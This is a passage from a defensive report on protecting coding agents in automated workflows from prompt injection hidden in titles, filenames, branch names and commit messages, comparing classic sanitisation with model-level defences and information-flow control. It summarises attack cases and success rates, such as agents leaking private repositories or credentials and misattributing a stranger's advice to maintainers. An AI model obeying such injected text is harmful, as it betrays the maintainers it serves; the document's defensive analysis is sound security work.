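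If a change has no stated purpose, an agent may still notice that it removes a safety check, but can't tell whether the author meant to remove it. The agent also can't judge whether a supposed fix, even a secure one, solves the problem it was written for.

A change's stated purpose can even help expose an attack. In tests by Mitropoulos and colleagues, reviewing agents sometimes noticed that a change did the opposite of what was described. Claude Code accepted one harmful change when its description was bland, but rejected it when it was described as adding a protection that the code actually removed. Withholding the description would have removed this contradiction and made the attack more likely to succeed.

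Maintainers can keep most of the benefit by splitting the review into two steps. The agent first looks for security flaws using only the code, and the harness saves its findings. The agent then reads the description and checks whether the change does what the author claims. The second step can add findings, but only a person can dismiss those from the first. Thornton's paired reviews support keeping findings from both steps, but none of these studies tested this arrangement with hostile titles or commit messages.

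## Which older sanitisation practices work for language models?

Programmers had dependable defenses against command injection long before agents existed, and most of them have an obvious counterpart for language models. A practice carries over fully if it gives the same guarantee with a model as with a shell or a database, and partly if it only makes attacks less likely or stops only some kinds of attack.

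### Keeping code and data apart

Many programs keep their records in databases and query them in a language called SQL. Early web applications often built a query by pasting a visitor's text into a line of SQL. A surname such as O'Brien could break the query, much as the apostrophe in "Don't" broke the workflow script, and a hostile value could add a command of its own. This is SQL injection. The standard remedy is a parameterised query:

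```
SELECT email FROM members WHERE surname = ?
```

The program sends this line to the database and supplies the surname separately. The database parses the line with a question mark in place of the surname, and only then uses the surname. By then the query's structure is fixed, so nothing in the surname can change it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that parameterised queries, rather than better recognition of malicious queries, solved SQL injection. Environment variables protect workflow scripts in much the same way.

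Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which keeps instructions separate from data in a database. In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two leads developers to expect a complete fix. A database executes instructions but stores or compares data, whereas a model performs the same operation on all its text, predicting the next token. Developers can train a model to favour some parts of the text, or mark other parts as data, but neither gives it a built-in distinction between instructions and data.

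David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy" instead, an established term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so developers have to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks rather than expect to eliminate them.

The argument is a convincing case against promising a guarantee, but a model with no hard boundary may still ignore nearly all injected instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 935 existing instruction injections against a simulated agent using GPT-5.2. Only 0.2% succeeded, even without added defenses. But these were known attacks, and a new one might succeed more often.

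### Roles, tags and specially trained models

Message roles are the closest thing most models have to a parameterised query. A provider can encode role labels as reserved symbols that untrusted text can't contain, so the input can have a boundary between the user's request and a tool's output. However, the model may still follow instructions in the tool's output despite that boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested this using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate which role the model attributed to each piece of text. They trained the probes on identical passages with different role labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the labels.

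They then gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a conversation about gardening in which every part carried the "user" label. The style of the text outweighed its label. Passages written in the style of a model's private reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%, and as user text with a probability of only 2%.

Ye and colleagues also examined 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data. They grouped the attempts by how strongly the model mistook the injected text for text from a more trusted role. The success rate was 2% in the group with the least confusion and 70% in the group with the most. This is a correlation, and some of the texts may have been more persuasive for other reasons. Still, the result suggests that putting a commit message in a low-authority role offers limited protection if the message sounds like the maintainer.

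The tags that Li and colleagues found in almost all the harnesses they studied are a weaker boundary, because a hostile field can contain imitations of them. But David C notes that even putting outside content within XML tags, a common type of text marker, can make injection harder.

A developer can also tell the agent which text has authority. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 40 long tasks for agents with shell access, with hostile text placed in filenames, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. On a subset where attacks often worked, telling the agent that only the operator's task had authority reduced the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. That is a large improvement for a change to the prompt, but some attacks still worked, and the effect on ordinary work varied between models.

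*Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) describes StruQ, a method that puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains the model to follow only the instruction channel. This requires retraining the model and changing its interface, so a maintainer who uses a commercial model over the internet can't simply add it.

Perfect channel separation would be very valuable. *ResumeShield* (2026), a test of automated résumé screening, assumed that the model would never obey anything in the data channel. Under that assumption, all 72 injections worked without a defense and none worked with channel separation alone. The paper acknowledges that a hosted model without the necessary training "will respect a textual fence only partially".

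Training does not make that assumption true either. *ObliInjection* (2025) tested an optimised attack on small Llama models trained with StruQ and a related method, SecAlign. The researchers then retrained the SecAlign model on examples of this attack, but newly generated attacks still succeeded 53.3% of the time. Larger and newer models may resist better, but no published result shows that separation inside a model is as reliable as a parameterised query, so the practice carries over only partly.

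### Escaping

In JSON, a common format for structured data, a program escapes a quotation mark by putting a backslash before it, so that the parser does not read it as the end of the value. The protection is complete if the program escapes every character with a special meaning in that format.

A model can still follow instructions in escaped text, as Copilot Chat did with an apparently escaped filename in Tenable's test. Escaping might still help by preventing a field from imitating the structure of the surrounding prompt.

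Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested HTML escaping in Handlebars, a template language that some developers use to build prompts. Handlebars escapes inserted values for HTML by default. Rashidi compared six styles of text markers for roles and a plain instruction without markers. Escaping altered every marker in the three styles built from angle brackets, only some in a fourth style, and none in the two that rely on colons or hash signs.

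Rashidi then ran 5,760 trials on four models. GPT-4o mini abandoned its task for the attacker's in 68% of trials without escaping and 54% with it. Nearly all the improvement came from the attack styles that escaping had altered. The plain instruction succeeded 88% of the time without escaping and 90% with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attack in both conditions, so the choice of model mattered far more than escaping. The OpenAI models in the test are old, but the finding about which markers survive escaping doesn't depend on any model.

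Choi and colleagues found that escaping can fail even when it matches the format that the prompt uses. They studied text that imitates trusted data rather than giving instructions. For example, an agent may receive GitHub comments as JSON, with the author's name in one field and the comment in another. If the comment is correctly escaped, a JSON parser always keeps the two fields separate, but a crafted comment can still lead a model to attribute part of the text to someone else.

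Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, this attack worked in 31.3% to 43.3% of the JSON tests. Imitation punctuation that a JSON parser would reject worked about as well as escaped quotation marks. The models inferred the structure from its general appearance, so there was no exact list of characters to escape.

The researchers used the same weakness to make Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI attribute a stranger's advice to a maintainer. Each agent asked for approval before running the suggested command, but its explanation repeated the false attribution. So even when a harness gets an author's name from a trustworthy source and passes it on correctly, the model can still misread who wrote what.

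Removing the punctuation works better than escaping it. It reduced the attack success rate on JSON to between 0% and 3%, but it also lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary questions from 81–85% to 68–72%, because web addresses and file paths need many of the same characters.

Escaping does not defend language models against injected instructions. It gives some protection against text that imitates the surrounding structure, and programmers still need it wherever a conventional parser reads the field.

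### Character rules and length limits

A program can protect a shell by accepting only harmless characters, but which characters are harmless depends on the program that reads the name. Git refuses spaces, control characters and several punctuation marks in branch names, including colons, question marks and asterisks. Many of these have a meaning in Git's own notation. The rules were not designed to protect shells, as Lobacevski's branch-name demonstration showed. A stricter rule that allows only letters, digits and hyphens removes shell syntax, but a model can still read instructions written as hyphenated words.

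Length limits reduce how much an attacker can write, but they have to be severe to rule out instructions. A 20-character name made of lower-case letters, digits and hyphens (37 possible characters) can hold about 104 bits of information (20 × log₂ 37). Most useful branch names fit within 20 characters, but so does a short command. A short name can also direct the agent to longer text elsewhere, as Tenable's filenames did. Even a combined check can be too loose, as Li and colleagues found with Aider's language setting.

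Rules that restrict a field to approved values or patterns are much stronger than rules about which characters it may contain. A project could have its harness pass on a branch name only if it consists of "fix" or "feature" followed by an issue number. The maintainers would then have written every word the model could see in the name, and an outsider could only pick one of the two words and supply a number. The harness could leave out any other name without rejecting the contribution. This protection is nearly complete, but it suits only fields that don't need free text.

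Blocking suspicious phrases is a more common extension of the same idea. David C advises caution about it because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Trained detectors are more flexible than a list of phrases, but they also miss a lot:

- On the difficult subset of *INFUSE*, Nguyen and colleagues found that about 44% of attacks still worked with separate guard models, compared with 58.2% without a defense.
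- Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections that Choi and colleagues used, or 34.9%. It flagged none of their 108 attacks that imitated trusted data.

Character and length rules therefore partly work for language models. They limit what an attacker can write and should stay in place to protect the shell, but they don't make the permitted text safe for a model.

### Removing text that people can't see

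Filters for invisible characters remove differences between what a person sees and what a program reads. They are useful with language models because attackers exploit these differences to hide instructions. Microsoft (2026) reports finding injection attempts in public repositories that targeted several vendors' agents. In one attempt, the instructions were inside an HTML comment.

Claude Code Action, Anthropic's component for running Claude in GitHub workflows, removes HTML comments, invisible characters, the alternative text of images, hidden HTML attributes and HTML entities (codes that stand for characters). Anthropic warns that new ways around the filter may emerge, and recommends that maintainers review the raw text of outside contributions before Claude processes it. This advice is sensible, but the review adds back some of the work the agent was supposed to save.

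GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents in automated jobs, has a broader filter. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes how it treats titles, descriptions and comments before the agent starts:

| Change to the text | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| Puts mentions of users in code formatting | Avoids sending unwanted notifications |
| Puts phrases such as "fixes #123" in code formatting | Avoids linking issues automatically |
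| Replaces the angle brackets of XML and HTML tags with parentheses | Prevents injection through tags |
| Redacts web addresses outside an approved list | Reduces the risk of data leaks |
| Normalises look-alike Unicode characters | Prevents visual imitation |
| Removes control characters | Protects terminals from hidden commands |
| Cuts text off at 0.5 MB or 65,000 lines | Limits the amount of text |

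Several of these changes mainly protect people or conventional software. The two most relevant to the model are the treatment of tags, which makes the harness's markers harder to imitate, and the redaction of web addresses. Redaction would have removed the link in the attack on Docker's assistant, where a repository's description sent the agent to an outside page. It would not stop a filename from directing an agent to another file in the same repository.

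An ordinary sentence in a title passes through the filter unchanged. GitHub's diagram labels the filtered text "Safe for AI consumption", which is too strong. The limits of 0.5 MB and 65,000 lines are far too high to constrain a title.

A filter also protects only the text that passes through it. GitHub lists titles, descriptions and comments as inputs to its filter, but not branch names, commit messages or filenames. An agent may fetch those with a tool after the filter has run. A defender should therefore check each route by which text enters the context.

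Removing hidden text works for language models as it does for other software, but it leaves in place visible text that nobody reads, so it is only a partial solution.

### Leaving the text out

The most reliable way to handle a hostile name is not to pass it on. A website can store an uploaded file under a generated number, so that no later program has to parse the name the visitor chose. Similarly, GitHub numbers pull requests, so a script can identify one without using its title.

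Removing the field works just as well with a model, since text that never enters the context can't influence the output. When Pasquini and colleagues tested placeholders on error logs, the placeholders stopped every attack the team repeated. But the harness has to remove the field from every route into the context. For example, a filename left out of a directory listing may still appear in the record of changes.

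Text moved into a structured format can still contain instructions, because a field such as "summary" can carry them if it accepts free text. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a test of 173 data-theft attacks, all of which had worked against an undefended agent. When the only defence was a check that used structured JSON, 49 of them (28.3%) still worked.

An opaque identifier also needs to be unpredictable if any of the stranger's text remains nearby. Browser agents often number the buttons and links on a page, and a product review could contain text labelled with one of those numbers. Choi and colleagues found that this attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, because the browser used random identifiers. In their separate tests on web pages, random identifiers cut the attack's success rate from 33–100% to zero. When they assumed that the attacker had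 guessed the identifier, the attack succeeded 60–100% of the time.

They also tried adding a random code to the field names in JSON and telling the model to trust only fields with that code. This cut the attacks' success rate to between 0% and 3%, with little loss of accuracy for most models. In a fuller test with an agent, the rate fell only from 49.1% to 28.7%. The remaining attacks added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a list of payments to total. The agent didn't need to look up a particular field, so it never rejected the entry for lacking the code. An agent that counted a contributor's past commits might make a similar mistake.

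A harness can also filter content by author. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a system that labels each resource by how much the project trusts its source. The agent has a minimum trust level, and ordinary software withholds anything below it. The wording of a hostile comment can't influence this check, because no model reads the comment to make the decision.

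Leaving out text written by strangers suits background material, such as their comments on an issue that a maintainer has asked an agent to fix. It doesn't help when the agent has to review a stranger's contribution. Omission still works fully with language models for any field the task doesn't need. For other fields, the defender has to give up useful information or accept some risk.

### A workflow with three possible answers

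If a model has to read a hostile field, software can still restrict what the model's answer is able to do. Hamsen and colleagues published a sample workflow that does this, along with their account of the attacks on Datadog. It uses Claude to label pull requests by their titles:

1. The workflow puts the title in an environment variable.
2. A tool called jq writes the title and the pull request's number to a JSON file.
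3. Claude reads that file and writes "new-feature", "bug-fix" or "documentation" to a second file. Its permissions allow it to read only the first file and edit only the second.
4. A script reads the first line of Claude's file. If the line is not exactly one of the three answers, the job fails.
5. A final step receives the answer through another environment variable and applies the label.

The environment variables protect the shell from both the contributor's title and Claude's answer, and jq escapes the title correctly for a JSON parser. Neither measure stops Claude from following an instruction in the title. Reading the title from a file may help a little, because Claude then receives it as tool output rather than as part of the prompt, but that only affects how much weight Claude gives it.

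The file permissions and the list of three answers limit the model. If those limits hold, a hostile title can at worst make the model choose the wrong label, because the final step can only apply one of three labels. That choice carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information.

An outsider may also be able to see when a job fails, and this fourth outcome raises the limit to log₂ 4, or 2 bits per run. Editing the title starts a new run, so someone could collect a little information each time. This would matter if Claude could read a secret, but the permitted file contains only the title and number, which the contributor already knows.

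The limits on Claude's step may not always hold. The step needs a key for Anthropic's service, and Microsoft found that Claude Code's file access could reach a workflow's secrets in versions before 2.1.128. Anthropic fixed this by blocking access to the sensitive system files involved. The workflow also fetches the proposed code, so the harness might load a rule file that the contributor had changed, even though Claude's own permissions don't include that file. The check on the answer is more reliable than the file permissions because it is a short piece of ordinary code that runs after Claude has finished.

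It also depends on checking the answer's value and not just its format. If the workflow accepted a category and a free-text explanation, a hostile title could influence the explanation. Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review extracted credentials through a free-text field of this kind, a written security finding.

A wrong label can still do damage if another program relies on it. If a project skipped its security tests for changes labelled "documentation", a misleading title could get code past those tests. The label should therefore help people sort their work, and should not grant any permission.

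The sample is also limited in practice because it uses the pull_request trigger, which normally gives no secrets to runs from a fork. Claude would therefore have no key and couldn't label an outsider's contribution. A maintainer could switch to pull_request_target, but Hamsen and colleagues advise strictly against it. The published version is therefore best suited to contributors who already have access to the repository.

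Labelling is unusually easy to restrict because the model only has to choose from a fixed set of answers, such as three labels. Broader tasks like code review need open-ended answers to be useful, so they require limits on the whole system around the model.

### Verdicts on the practices

These conclusions apply to models that read text written by outsiders. The older practices still protect shells, databases and other parsers, and adding an agent is no reason to remove them.

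| Practice | Closest measure for a model | Does it carry over? | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping code and data apart | Message roles, tags, models trained on separate channels | Partly | The model can still follow text marked as data |
| Escaping | Escaping a field before adding it to the prompt | Not against instructions; partly against imitated structure | Ordinary sentences, and escaped punctuation that the model misreads |
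| Character and length rules | The same rules, or a fixed set of whole values | Partly; almost fully for fixed values | Short instructions, and names that point to longer text |
| Removing hidden text | The same filters, applied before the model reads the text | Fully for the hidden text they remove; partly overall | Visible instructions, and fields that bypass the filter |
| Omitting or replacing a field | Leaving it out of the context, or using an unpredictable identifier | Fully for text that is removed from every route | Fields that the task needs |
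| Checking a value before using it | Accepting only fixed answers from the model | Fully as a limit on the answer's form | A wrong choice among the permitted answers |

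## What limits the damage when an agent follows a hostile field?

No sanitisation practice stops a model from following every hostile title or filename, so a defender has to plan for runs in which it follows one. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which explains the design of GitHub Agentic Workflows, assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

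An injected instruction usually does serious harm only if three conditions hold in the same run: hostile text reaches the agent; the agent can use a secret, private data or a powerful tool; and the agent can send information out or change something.

GitHub's own product met all three conditions in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that an outsider could obtain data from private repositories by posting one crafted issue in a public one. Without read access to the private repositories, the agent could not have leaked their data.

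| Measure | Condition it removes | What a hostile field can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Checking who starts the agent | Some input from strangers | Reach the agent when a trusted person starts it |
| Short-lived tokens with few permissions | Some access | Misuse the permissions that remain |
| Keeping secrets away from the agent | Access to secrets | Misuse tools and private files |
| Narrow tools | Access to powerful commands | Misuse the permitted tools |
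| Network allowlist | Outlets to other servers | Send data through a permitted site |
| Checking writes before they take effect | Most outlets to the repository | Put false statements in a permitted comment |

Limits on tools and permissions don't prevent a misleading code review, as the *GitInject* tests found.

### Tokens, secrets and tools

An agent that reviews code needs to read the code and post a comment, so under least privilege its token shouldn't let it push changes. Hamsen and colleagues describe a Datadog system that gives each workflow a short-lived, minimal-permission credential at run time. They also recommend giving a secret only to the step that needs it. The attacks on Nx and Cline both relied on long-lived publishing tokens.

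Separate steps may not be enough if they run on the same machine. GitHub warns that an agent with a shell can look for credentials in environment variables, settings files, logs and information about running processes. Agentic Workflows therefore puts the agent in a container without credentials. The agent sends its model requests through a proxy in another container, which holds the model key, and reaches its tools through a gateway that holds the tools' keys. A hostile title could still make the agent waste model calls or misuse a tool, but the agent has no key to reveal.

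Coding agents also need compilers and other software from the host machine, so GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of the host's files and covers selected paths with empty folders. This is practical, but the agent could still read a secret in a path that nobody thought to cover.

OpenAI takes a simpler approach in its component for running Codex in workflows. By default, it removes Codex's ability to run commands as an administrator, which helps protect the OpenAI key on the same machine. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* also recommends running Codex as the last step of a job, so that no later step inherits anything Codex has changed.

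Tool permissions can be broader than they look. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out that the Unix `find` command can also run code on each file it matches. They suggest giving the agent a purpose-built search tool instead.

In Agentic Workflows, a firewall limits which servers the agent can contact, and the agent can't write to GitHub directly. It puts its proposed changes in a buffer. After the agent exits, ordinary software checks that the workflow allows each type of change, limits their number (to three pull requests, for example), and removes secrets and unwanted links. These checks can stop an agent from flooding a project with issues, but they can't detect a false but plausible comment.

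After an agent takes an unexpected action, an investigator can search logs for the text that preceded it. GitHub records activity at the firewall, proxy and gateway, and OpenAI can export Codex's tool results, approval decisions and blocked network requests.

### Who may start a run

By default, only people with write access to the repository can start OpenAI's Codex component, but a project can list other users who may start it too. Anthropic's component has a similar rule and a setting that waives it for chosen users. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* reports that a misconfiguration involving this setting could let attackers steal GitHub tokens. Waiving the rule is safest for jobs such as labelling issues, where the token can do little else.

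GitHub's *Example* for automated maintenance shows that Agentic Workflows can check an author's relationship to the project before the agent starts. If the check fails, the model never receives the author's text, so a stranger can't keep opening pull requests until one manipulates the agent.

These checks verify who starts the run, but someone else may have written the text the agent reads. This is normal in code review. When a maintainer requests a review of a stranger's pull request, the maintainer passes the check, and the agent then reads the stranger's branch name and commit messages.

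### A file assistant that can't trust filenames

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six patterns for building agents, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They accept that an agent built this way can't do everything a general-purpose agent can.

Their first case study is an assistant that finds and organises files on a computer. A user might ask it to move all tax-related PDFs into one folder. The attacker controls some of the files, including their names. The paper compares five designs:

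| Design | What the model sees | What it can do | Which tasks suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shell | Names, contents and command output | Run any command | None in principle |
| Shell with approval | The same | Run any command the user approves | Long tasks, which need many approvals |
| Action selector | Only the user's request | Choose from predefined commands | Most searches that require judgment about a file |
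| Plan, then execute | The request while planning, and file data afterwards | Use only the commands in its plan | Tasks where one result determines the next command |
| Controller with isolated models | The controller sees the request and restricted answers; each isolated model sees one file | The controller runs commands; the isolated models only answer | Tasks that don't divide into simple questions about each file |

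The action selector is immune to hostile filenames because filenames never reach the model. But programmers have to anticipate every useful command, and the assistant loses most of its ability to decide whether a vaguely named file is about tax.

Planning first limits which commands the assistant can run, but an attacker could still change what those commands act on. Suppose the plan allows only searching for files and moving them. A hostile file can't make the assistant send an email, but it could cause the assistant to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

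In the last design, a separate model looks at each file and answers yes or no to a question such as "Is this about tax?" A hostile file can end up in the wrong folder, but it can't affect how the assistant treats the other files. An attacker could cause the same misfiling by naming a file "tax return".

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that the controller never looks at the files' contents, but they don't specify how it refers to the files. If it received an ordinary directory listing, it would read the hostile file names. A safe version would identify each file to the controller by number and have conventional software substitute the real names when moving the files.

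Another example task is to identify songs and rename the files by artist and title. A yes-or-no answer isn't enough here, because the new name needs free text. Software could insert that text without showing it to the controller, which would protect the current run, but the new filename could then be a hostile metadata field that another agent might read later.

The paper's safest design for a coding agent is more restrictive. An isolated model converts outside code and documentation into a formal list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most, so the agent loses all examples and explanations. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an injection is unlikely to survive this, but 30 characters are enough for a short instruction. The design couldn't support code review, since a reviewer has to see the code.

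### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is a more flexible approach. Each piece of data has a label that records where it came from, and a policy limits what data with that label can influence. Denning published a mathematical model of the idea in 1976. Taint tracking is one way to apply it. ARGUS used taint tracking to follow branch names through workflows, and the earlier system TaintDroid used it to follow private data through Android apps.

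Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. An integrity label can list everyone who might have written a piece of data, and a confidentiality label can list everyone allowed to read it. When the agent combines x and y, the labels combine too:

writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

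When a result combines data from a maintainer and a stranger, either of them might have shaped it, so the system labels it untrusted. Ordinary software checks the data's labels before a tool call. It might allow a bank transfer only if trusted data led to the decision, and a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

A taint tracker can follow a value through each operation in a conventional program, but any part of a language model's input might have influenced any part of its output. FIDES therefore gives the output the combined label of everything in the context. A single untrusted filename would make all the agent's later decisions untrusted, and the policy would block its most useful tools.

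FIDES avoids this by replacing an untrusted value with a variable, such as "#title-1#". The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the value. If a task requires interpreting the text, a separate model without tools does so, and FIDES stores the answer in another variable. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023. Costa and colleagues add that a policy could let the planning model see a yes-or-no answer, because one bit can't hold an instruction.

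*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system in which the planning model writes a program before any untrusted data arrives. If a user asks for a pull request's title to be posted in the team's chat, the program fetches the title, stores it in a variable and sends the variable to the chat. A hostile title would appear in the chat, but it couldn't change the destination or add a step. CaMeL's interpreter also tracks labels on the data and checks policies as the program runs.

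### The price in unfinished tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, whose 97 ordinary tasks cover four simulated settings. The table shows the percentage of these tasks that agents using OpenAI's o1 model completed when nobody was attacking. The averages weight each setting equally.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
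| Ordinary agent with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| FIDES with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

In tests with GPT-4o, no attacks succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks on. By comparison, 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without the checks, after the researchers removed misjudged cases. The security guarantee depends on these checks, and with them FIDES performs about 23 percentage points worse than an ordinary agent. The 6.3-point gap reported in the paper's summary is for FIDES without the checks.

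Both models are old, and a newer one would probably handle variables better. But it couldn't recover every lost task, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

CaMeL has done worse in comparisons by other teams. In *SecureClaw* (2026), it blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against a policy, let 24 attacks through and completed 59 tasks. CaMeL completed about 40% of tasks with GPT-4.1 in *Kairos* (2026) and 30% with GPT-4o-mini in *AgentSys* (2026). All three papers present rival systems, so their versions of CaMeL may not have been well tuned, but the results are fairly consistent.

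One difficulty with CaMeL is that its planning model has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that developers must therefore document the format of every tool's output in advance. CaMeL also uses more computation, raising output tokens from about 13,000 to 456,000 on 17 computer-use tasks in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026).

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) examine where CaMeL's protection comes from. They paired each of 16 banking tasks with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never call, so writing the program first was generally enough to stop it. Labels mattered mainly for the other 47. Turning on CaMeL's policy checks blocked every attack in the completed runs but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed to 37.5%, about half the previous level.

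They also found a gap in CaMeL's labels. If a program changes a variable only when a secret condition is true, CaMeL marks the variable as secret when the change happens but not when the program skips it. An unchanged variable therefore reveals that the condition was false. Researchers have known about this problem in taint tracking since the 1970s.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose label tracking has a computer-checked proof. Its programs can explicitly "endorse" an untrusted value, which means treating it as trusted from then on. Their agent completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with checks, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file described, and the attacker had changed the file. Information-flow control can block that attack only by refusing the task. A maintainer creates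 the same problem by telling an agent to follow whatever instructions are in an issue's title.

### Are names labelled as well as contents?

These systems can label any field, but someone has to decide which fields are untrusted. Costa and colleagues treated a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. That rule makes for a clear experiment but would work poorly in a real project, because a branch name would count as trusted until someone added a branch-name attack to the benchmark.

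The rule did cover some names. Slack channel names were untrusted, so FIDES hid them. In one task, the user asked a simpler version of the agent to add Alice to the channel with the fewest messages. The agent completed the task without reading any of the channel names. It received them as variables, fetched the messages in each channel, and passed the variable for the channel with the fewest to the tool that adds members.

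Listings can also cause failures. In another Slack task, the agent requested the full channel list even though the user had already named the channel. This made its context untrusted, and the task failed. A coding agent that routinely lists a whole repository could lose access to its tools in the same way.

A variable meant to hide text from the planning model can reveal some of it through its identifier. FIDES builds some identifiers from the keys in a tool's output, and in one published example the identifier contained a hotel's name. That was harmless because the user had typed the name. But if a tool used filenames as keys, a filename written by a stranger could reach the planning model in the identifier. Numbered identifiers would avoid this.

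GitHub's integrity filtering, which GitHub Next compares to FIDES, labels whole items such as issues, pull requests and commits. It gives the highest trust level to any commit on the default branch, whoever wrote it. A merge is good evidence that a maintainer accepted the code, but the maintainer may not have read the commit message or the names of all the new files. After the merge, a hostile commit message would have the same trust level as one from the project's owner.

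The filter also applies only to content that the agent requests from GitHub, so a directory listing from the agent's local copy of the repository doesn't pass through it. By default, the filter excludes outside contributors' items in public repositories, but it isn't active in private ones. GitHub Next says the system tracks secrecy labels but doesn't yet enforce them, so it can't prevent a leak from one repository to another. The "allowed-repos" setting, which limits which repositories an agent can read, is the more useful protection against a leak like GitLost.

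### What should a person see before approving?

Human approval can stop an action that every automatic check has allowed, but only if the person can tell what they are approving. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that users of the file assistant would have to confirm many commands they don't understand, and that an attacker could easily make a harmful command look innocent.

An approval request should therefore show the exact action, any data being sent, and its destination. It should reveal invisible characters, because an agent could use them to hide private information in an ordinary-looking email. It should also identify values that came from strangers. "Send the report to this address" looks routine, but a user would probably hesitate if the harness added that the address came from an outside contributor's commit message. The harness should identify these sources from its own records,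 since Choi and colleagues found that models repeated false attributions when asking for approval.

The approval should also cover only what the person saw. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a flaw that let a collaborator without write access add data to a run after a maintainer had authorised it.

Even clear confirmation requests become less useful when a user sees dozens a day. Nearly all of an agent's commands are harmless, so an agent that asks before every one trains its user to click "yes". Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research in which people stopped reading notifications that annoyed them. Neither paper measures how quickly this happens with coding agents.

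Marking untrusted data could reduce approval requests by limiting them to cases where that data would influence a consequential action. Holding an agent's proposed changes until the run ends, as GitHub's harness does, would also help, because a maintainer could review two comments and a label together instead of approving dozens of commands during the run.

Some attacks would still get past a careful reviewer. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a hijacked coding agent adds a line of code that requires a malicious package, instead of asking to install it. The build later fails, and the developer installs the package to fix it.
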